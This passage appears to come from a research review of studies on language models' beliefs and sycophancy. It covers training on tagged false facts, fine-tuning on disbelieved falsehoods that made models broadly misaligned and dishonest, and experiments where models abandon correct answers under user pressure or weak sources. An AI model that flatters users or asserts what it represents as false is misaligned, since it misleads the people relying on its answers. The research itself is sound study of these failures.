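The model often came close to one trained on thousands of documents about a single false fact when both were asked about the fact's consequences or for rough estimates that depended on it. It did less well when the user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite. In those cases it kept the false fact more often than the original model did, but less often than the model trained on that fact alone.

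Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs that the model internally represented the fact as false. They used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words a model's activations are pushing its output towards, to measure how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, a false fact in the prompt produced a clear signal. In the trained model, a false fact in the tag produced about as little of this signal as a true one. When they put the same false statements in the trained model's prompt without the tag, the signal was weaker than in the original model but stronger than with the tag. The tag therefore affected how the model processed the claim. A weak signal is only indirect evidence of belief, because a model could go along with a claim without representing the word "false".

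The method worked less well in a larger model. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, a 27-billion-parameter model followed the tag in about 90% of its answers, but it usually cited the tag as its source, and followed it without citing it in at most 20%. Sutradhar and Roger reduced such citations in smaller models by rewarding answers that didn't mention the source. They acknowledge that this may only have taught the models to stop mentioning the tag, without changing how much they believed the fact.

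The tag contained the word "facts" from the start, but the original model treated its contents as information somebody had supplied. The model came to treat the tag as a sign of truth only after training on thousands of documents that agreed with whatever the tag contained. A tag's meaning therefore depends on how the model is trained with it. To make a tag mean "someone said this", developers would presumably need to train a model on both true and false tagged claims and reward it for telling them apart.

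### The side effects of training a model to say what it disbelieves

Training can also make a model assert a claim that it still represents as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that such training can make the model misaligned, even when the claim is harmless.

They began with wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, one of the mildest answers put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one of the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each level, then asked it unrelated questions. After training on the mathematics answers, 4% of its responses were misaligned at the mildest level and over 60% at the most extreme, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, training on answers to which the original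 model had assigned lower probability produced more misalignment.

The trained models gave wrong answers to open questions in the subject. But when given a multiple-choice question with a true and a false answer, they still gave the true one a higher probability. A truth probe had become less able to tell true answers from false ones. The researchers call this disagreement *internal inconsistency* and suggest that it causes the misalignment. This part of the study can't establish the cause, because the answers a model finds least believable are also the strangest.

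A second experiment kept the false claims the same and varied how the model learned them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts on which the original model strongly preferred the truth. For each fact, they generated two sets of false training answers. One set came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent story in which the false version was true. They then trained on the questions and answers alone, without the instructions or the story.

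Both kinds of training made the model state the false claim. The probe's average score for the true version minus its average score for the false one measured how much of the original belief survived. Across facts, the more of the original belief survived, the more misaligned the model was. The correlation was 0.96 for the instructed answers and 0.80 for those based on a story, leaving out one exceptional fact. The story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and it usually left the model representing the false version as truer.

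Screening the training data wouldn't have revealed the problem. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset as harmful, though it flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice used for comparison. A method that measures character traits from a model's activations detected that the data was false but couldn't predict which dataset would cause more misalignment.

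The result matters for developers who update models with new facts. A true update can contradict what a model learned earlier, so the model may treat it as false. Checking that the model repeats the new fact is not enough, because a model that repeats it without treating it as true may become misaligned. However, the experiment covered only 12 facts and one kind of fine-tuning, and the two sets of answers also differed in wording. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test synthetic document fine-tuning, which may behave differently because it often changes what the model treats as true.

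The findings also fit the prediction by Marks and colleagues that training a model to lie about one thing will make it lie about others. In the first experiment, measures of dishonesty and overconfidence in the model's activations rose as the answers became more wrong.

Removing the instructions from the training data may have made this worse, because the model then had nothing to attribute the false answers to. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment with pretending, the instruction stayed in the training conversations, and the model did not carry the false claims into its ordinary answers. A related technique, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave open whether inoculation prompting would prevent misalignment caused by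 harmless falsehoods.

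## Does marking a claim as someone's opinion reduce sycophancy?

A user can often get a model to assert a false claim by saying "I think the answer is B". This is called factual sycophancy. An obvious remedy is to present the claim as someone else's opinion, for example by rewriting "I'm sure the Earth is flat" as "Anna is sure the Earth is flat". Whether this should work depends on why models agree with their users.

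### Approval or evidence?

One explanation for sycophancy is that models seek approval, because training on people's ratings rewards agreement. The other is that sycophancy is an error of *in-context updating*, which means revising an answer in response to information in the prompt or conversation. On this view, the model treats the user's claim as evidence but gives it too much weight.

The two explanations make different predictions:

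| Situation | If models seek approval | If models overweight claims as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A friend of the user makes the claim | Little effect | About the same effect as the user |
| A textbook makes the claim | Little effect | A larger effect than the user |
| The user won't see the answer | Less agreement | The same agreement |
| The model has had only pre-training | Little sycophancy | Some sycophancy already |

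Crediting the claim to Anna instead of the user would nearly eliminate sycophancy if models only sought the user's approval. But if models give people's claims too much weight as evidence, the change will help only if Anna seems less reliable than the user. Crediting the claim to a geologist, who may seem more reliable, could make sycophancy worse.

A model should sometimes change its answer when a source disagrees with it. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives its own answer a probability of 95% and option B a probability of 2%. A source then says the answer is B. If the source is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other options, the probability of B rises to 62% by Bayes' rule, so the model should switch. If the source is right half the time, the probability of B rises only to 16%, and if it is right 20% of the time, to 4%. A model can therefore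 reason well and still follow a reliable source to a wrong answer, but abandoning a confident answer for an unsupported guess is usually bad reasoning.

### Changing who makes the claim

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested these predictions on two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and on the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the option tempting, they chose the wrong answer that another model rated most likely. They credited it to one of these sources:

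- the user, as in "I believe the answer is C";
- a friend or another person with no stated expertise;
- a professor or other expert;
- a textbook, encyclopedia or other reference work;
- several independent sources that agreed;
- a lookup tool that the model itself had called.

All of these sources swayed the models. The credible ones swayed them far more often than the user did, which the approval explanation doesn't predict. However, the user swayed them more often than a friend did, although neither gave a reason for the claim, and that difference fits the approval explanation.

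The models also followed a source more often as the accuracy stated in the prompt rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. A user's report that a tool had returned the answer swayed most models nearly as much as a real tool result. The apparent support for a claim therefore mattered more than how the claim reached the model, so users can gain influence by saying they looked something up.

In another test, the user and an outside source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues swapped which answer each endorsed, so that neither had the more tempting one overall. When the models changed their answer, they favored the answer from the source presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin. If the models were mainly sycophantic toward the user, they should have favored the user's answer instead.

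#### When the user can't see the answer

The last of these tests varied the audience. Some prompts said that the user would see the answer and might reply, while others said that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

To check whether the models had ignored the information about the audience, the researchers asked them who would receive the answer. They also gave the models a choice between an option that earned points only if the user received the response and one that earned a fixed number regardless, so the better choice could depend on the audience. These checks indicated that the models could identify the audience and act on that information.

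This is good evidence that the models weren't answering to please the user, but weaker evidence of how they came to behave this way. Training that often rewarded agreement may have given a model a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees its answer. Both versions of the prompt also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any attempt to please.

#### Less sycophantic or just harder to move?

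Shapira and colleagues then compared how often models adopted an answer from the user with how often they adopted one from a source described as trustworthy. This time, the model had originally got half the questions wrong, and for those the added sentence endorsed the right answer.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
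| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

On a test that included only users' claims, Opus 5 would appear much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also ignored most of the credible sources, including ones that would have corrected its mistakes, and a source's credibility had little effect on its answers. Sonnet 5 gave in to users far more often, but it distinguished more between a user's guess and a credible source.

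### Removing 1,000 weights

Opus 5 may simply hold its answers more firmly, so a comparison between models can't show that sycophancy and useful updating share a mechanism. Shapira and colleagues looked for one in two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion:

1. They collected 512 answers in which the model had given in to an unsupported user, and 512 ordinary answers that they wanted to leave unchanged.
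2. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the penalty *ℓ* on the sycophantic answers. The estimate is −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*, and a high value means that removing the weight should make those answers less likely.
3. They protected the weights that mattered most for the ordinary answers. Of the rest, they set the 1,000 highest-ranked to zero, which is about one in ten million.

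On new questions with the same kinds of user pressure, the share of answers that changed fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Scores on reading, knowledge and coding tests mostly stayed close to their original levels.

None of the examples used to choose the weights involved an outside source. Removing them nevertheless weakened the models' response to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. The figures show how far a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it endorsed:

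| Model | Claim | Before removal | After removal | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 35% |
| Llama | Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 53% |
| Qwen | User endorses a wrong answer | 16.37 | 9.42 | 42% |
| Qwen | Reliable source endorses the right answer | 24.86 | 18.72 | 25% |

In Llama, the removal weakened useful corrections more than it weakened sycophancy. In Qwen it was somewhat selective in the right direction.

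The researchers also repeated the selection using only examples in which models followed reliable sources, and it picked 39% of the same weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. For comparison, selecting for sycophancy again with different examples picked about 85% and 70% of the same weights, while selecting for factual recall picked about 1%. Sycophancy and following reliable sources therefore rely partly on the same weights.

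Sycophancy is hard to solve just by keeping attributed and asserted content apart, because a model can correctly represent that the user said B and the textbook said C and still have to decide how much weight to give each statement. Giving the user's word no weight would be a mistake, because users are often right. The model also needs to estimate how reliable each speaker is, which Scientist AI is supposed to infer when it treats a user's opinion as evidence.

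Other kinds of sycophancy may work differently. Removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or excessive support for them in personal conflicts. Approval may matter more in those cases, where the user offers no factual claim to evaluate.

### "I think" and "she thinks"

Studies that attribute a user's belief to someone else mostly find that it then influences the model less. *BASIL* (2025) compared how far models shifted towards an outcome when the user believed in it and when a third party did. The shift was 0.48 for the user's belief and −0.11 for the third party's in one set of results, and 1.11 and 0.25 in another. Both beliefs gave the models the same information, so the larger shift for the user's belief is evidence for the approval explanation.

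*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared two versions of a prompt. One stated an opinion in the first person, from a user who claimed advanced expertise, and the other attributed it to a third person, such as a professor of computer science. According to *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), the first-person version produced more sycophancy. The user's claimed level of expertise made almost no difference.

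This conflicts with the finding by Shapira and colleagues that professors sway models more than users do. The choice of models may explain the conflict, since *When Truth Is Overridden* tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested models of similar size and found that the weight a model gives to users and professors depends on how its developer trained it. Crediting a claim to an expert therefore does not reliably reduce its influence, and in the newest models it probably increases it.

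#### How firmly the user puts it

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, measured how much models respond to a speaker's certainty. They used 500 questions of each of three kinds, none with an agreed right answer: whether the author of a Reddit post was in the wrong, which of two written answers was better, and yes-or-no debate questions. To each question they added a sentence that leaned one way or the other, such as "It is probably the case" or "It is probably not the case". The score is

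*S* = log₁₀ [*P*(yes | nudged towards yes) / *P*(yes | nudged towards no)],

with a tiny constant added to both probabilities to avoid dividing by zero. A score of 0 means that the nudges made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model said yes ten times as often when nudged towards it. These were the lowest and highest average scores among the six models:

| Question | Lowest score | Highest score |
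|---|---|---|
| Was the author in the wrong? | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.13 | Mistral Large 3, 0.52 |
| Which answer is better? | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 | Mistral Large 3, 1.35 |
| Debate questions | Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.06 | Gemma 3, 0.66 |

Scores generally rose as the wording became more certain, most consistently when the sentence was an instruction. When Mistral was instructed to consider that the author was "maybe", "probably" or "certainly" in the wrong, its scores were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.64. These scores mean it blamed the author about two, three and four times as often as when the prompt suggested the opposite.

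Bhalla and Gligorić count any such shift as sycophancy, because the added sentences contain no facts or arguments. This definition is slightly too strict, since people who are certain may be right more often than people who are guessing. But certainty alone can hardly justify shifts of this size.

Yao and colleagues found a sign that a user's certainty works partly as pressure. "I insist the answer is B" swayed models more than "I think the answer might be B". When the opinion came from a professor or a stranger, "said" usually had more effect than "insisted". If certainty counted only as evidence, it should have made all three speakers more persuasive. But "insisted" may suggest that somebody had disagreed, so this isn't conclusive.

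A user who writes "I really want the answer to be B" expresses a wish but offers no evidence for B. Shapira and colleagues found that prompts like this changed 57.7% of Llama's correct answers, about the same as statements of belief or doubt. In Qwen they changed 73.6%, compared with 51.3% for statements of belief or doubt. These changes are hard to explain as responses to evidence.

Simply naming an option makes a model more likely to pick it, so some of the effect may come from neither approval-seeking nor treating the claim as evidence. Yao and colleagues tested the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't endorse B. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Studies without such a control probably overstate how much models weigh the claim itself.

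### Where in training does sycophancy arise?

Some of the evidence for the approval explanation comes from the training data. Yao and colleagues cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answers people preferred. If preference training causes sycophancy, models should show little of it before that stage.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families, from the pre-trained base model to the released one. They separated two things that an answer-change rate mixes together. The *gap* is how far ahead the model's own answer *a* is of the suggested answer *x* before anyone makes a suggestion:

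gap = log *P*(*a*) − log *P*(*x*).

The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces this gap. The answer can change to *x* only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A model that gives its answer a probability of 90% and *x* a probability of 5% has a gap of 2.9, while a model with probabilities of 50% and 30% has a gap of 0.5. A push of 2 changes the second model's answer but not the first's.

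Later training multiplied the typical gap between a model's answer and the closest alternative by two to twenty. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than base models when a claim appeared alongside the question, even though the claims pushed them at least as strongly. This made them less likely to abandon a right answer after a bad suggestion, but also less likely to correct a wrong one after a good suggestion.

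The base models also ranked sources much as the released models did. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of sources, such as a professor and an unreliable stranger, for each model family on four sets of questions. The base and released models agreed on which source ranked higher in 196 of 200 cases. This supports the evidence explanation, since the base models had not been trained on human approval.

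The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or an alternative. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Most released models abandoned over half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

Naming an alternative in the reply had an even larger effect. "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52% of the fine-tuned models' correct answers when it came with the question, and 61 to 100% when it came in the reply. In several models, it changed firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence would need more of it to give up a firmly held answer.

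Models appear to learn in pre-training to give weight to claims in the prompt, and in later training to back down when a user objects. Only the second behaviour fits the approval explanation well, and even there, preference training isn't the obvious cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the version fine-tuned only on example answers backed down most, and preference training reduced this tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every stage.

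Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion after testing three open model families on three benchmarks of factual questions, opinions and social situations. By the end of fine-tuning on example answers, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Much of the sycophancy may therefore come from imitating agreeable answers, without any reward for pleasing the user.

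Preferences could still be an indirect cause, because commercial models trained on human preferences generated a sizable share of the example answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also found that, in all three families, the preferred answers in the training data scored higher on a measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones.

Their results on factual questions seem to conflict with those of Yao and colleagues. The base models abandoned correct answers in 59 to 78% of cases, more often than the same models did after fine-tuning. However, the objections included arguments and citations as well as simple disagreement, and the models answered in free text instead of with a single letter. Base models may change their answers in response to apparent evidence but not simple disagreement, though neither study tests this directly.

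### Do models discount unreliable sources?

A model that treats claims as evidence should give little weight to a source it can identify as unreliable. *The SMeL Test* examined this with invented facts about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources such as *Encyclopedia Britannica*, Reddit and a fan-fiction site. Every prompt included a warning to ignore untrustworthy sources.

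In the simplest task, only one document answered the question, and it came from 4chan, a fan-fiction site or an unidentified author. The correct response was "I don't know." GPT-4o and o3 repeated the unreliable answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, repeating it 37 to 71% of the time, depending on the source.

The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. GPT-4o made errors in 10 to 34% of cases, and o3 in fewer than 10% for all but one pair of sources. They did worse when they had to summarize both documents. Material found only in the unreliable one appeared in 41 to 87% of o3's summaries.

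When asked, all the models could pick out the better sources. In one example, Gemini classified a fan-fiction story as non-factual in its reasoning but still included a grant programme from the story in its summary. Models that reasoned before answering generally did better, particularly at resolving contradictions.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones appear to take a source's reliability into account more consistently. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, the four 2026 models followed a source more often when its stated accuracy was higher, and usually preferred a credible source to the user. But those tests don't show whether a model will treat an answer as less likely because a bad source gave it, since on a question with ten options, even a source that is right 20% of the time is slight evidence for its answer.

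Yao and colleagues tested a worse source, a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". In every model they tested, the stranger's endorsement made an answer more likely, when it should have made it less likely. In base models, the endorsement had much the same effect as a bare mention of the option, and later training reduced that effect only slightly. Their main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so frontier models might do better.

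### Which interventions help models discriminate?

A good intervention should reduce a model's response to unsupported claims more than its response to well-supported ones. General warnings against sycophancy often fail this test. When Shapira and colleagues added instructions that mentioned only the user, models also followed credible sources less often. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across frontier models and 0.90 across open-weight models, where the researchers also tried adjusting activations directly.

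Such warnings can also have other drawbacks. One that asked Llama to avoid being overly agreeable cut the share of answers that changed under user pressure from 57.4% to 21.8%, but also lowered its score on a general knowledge exam from 57.0% to 35.9%. The same warning barely reduced sycophancy in Qwen. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling Llama 4 Scout not to be sycophantic made it *more* sycophantic on debate questions.

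*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found the same trade-off both with methods that change a model's training and with methods applied when it answers. It often remained even when the training aimed to reduce unsupported changes of mind while preserving justified ones. The two kinds of change relied on overlapping neurons and attention heads. Removing the part of a sycophancy direction that it shared with justified updating, then steering the model along the remainder, gave modest improvements that varied between models.

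Asking a model to consider the opposite claim looks more promising. Bhalla and Gligorić gave models ten worked examples of a five-step method. The model states what the user suggests, works out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, answers from general knowledge, answers while ignoring the user's assumption, and then decides. On debate questions with the most certain wording, the method reduced Claude Opus 4.6's sycophancy score from 1.40 to 0.02. Gemma remained somewhat sycophantic, and Claude Haiku leaned further against the user than before.

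Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to explicit evidence for or against a claim while using this method. This is the best sign so far that an intervention can improve discrimination. But the test covered only one model and questions without agreed answers, so it isn't clear that the method would preserve useful corrections on factual questions.

Information about a source's reliability also helps, at least in recent models, which follow accurate sources more often than inaccurate ones. Rewriting "I think" as "she thinks" is a more limited remedy. It removes the extra influence a claim has because it comes from the user, which is unjustified if the two people are equally likely to be right, but the claim can still sway the model as any other claim would. Yao and colleagues also cite experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which turning the user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy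 more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

Some recent models show almost no factual sycophancy in ordinary conversation. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) had other models estimate how strongly each prompt and each response supported a claim. The score is how far the response's log-odds moved for each unit the prompt's moved, multiplied by 100. Among flagship models in August 2026, scores ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. At a score of 28, a user's shift from 20% to 80% confidence in a claim might move the model from 40% to 59%. The study excluded prompts that contained new evidence, so a score near zero doesn't show whether a model would change its answer in response to good evidence.

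The same models did worse when the user assigned a task instead of discussing the claim. Scores on these prompts ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 scored 19, even though the researchers kept only tasks for which the truth of the claim clearly mattered. Models seem more likely to challenge a claim that the user raises for discussion than one the user takes for granted when assigning a task. This suggests that marking a claim as an opinion helps, but the pressure to complete the task may explain part of the difference.
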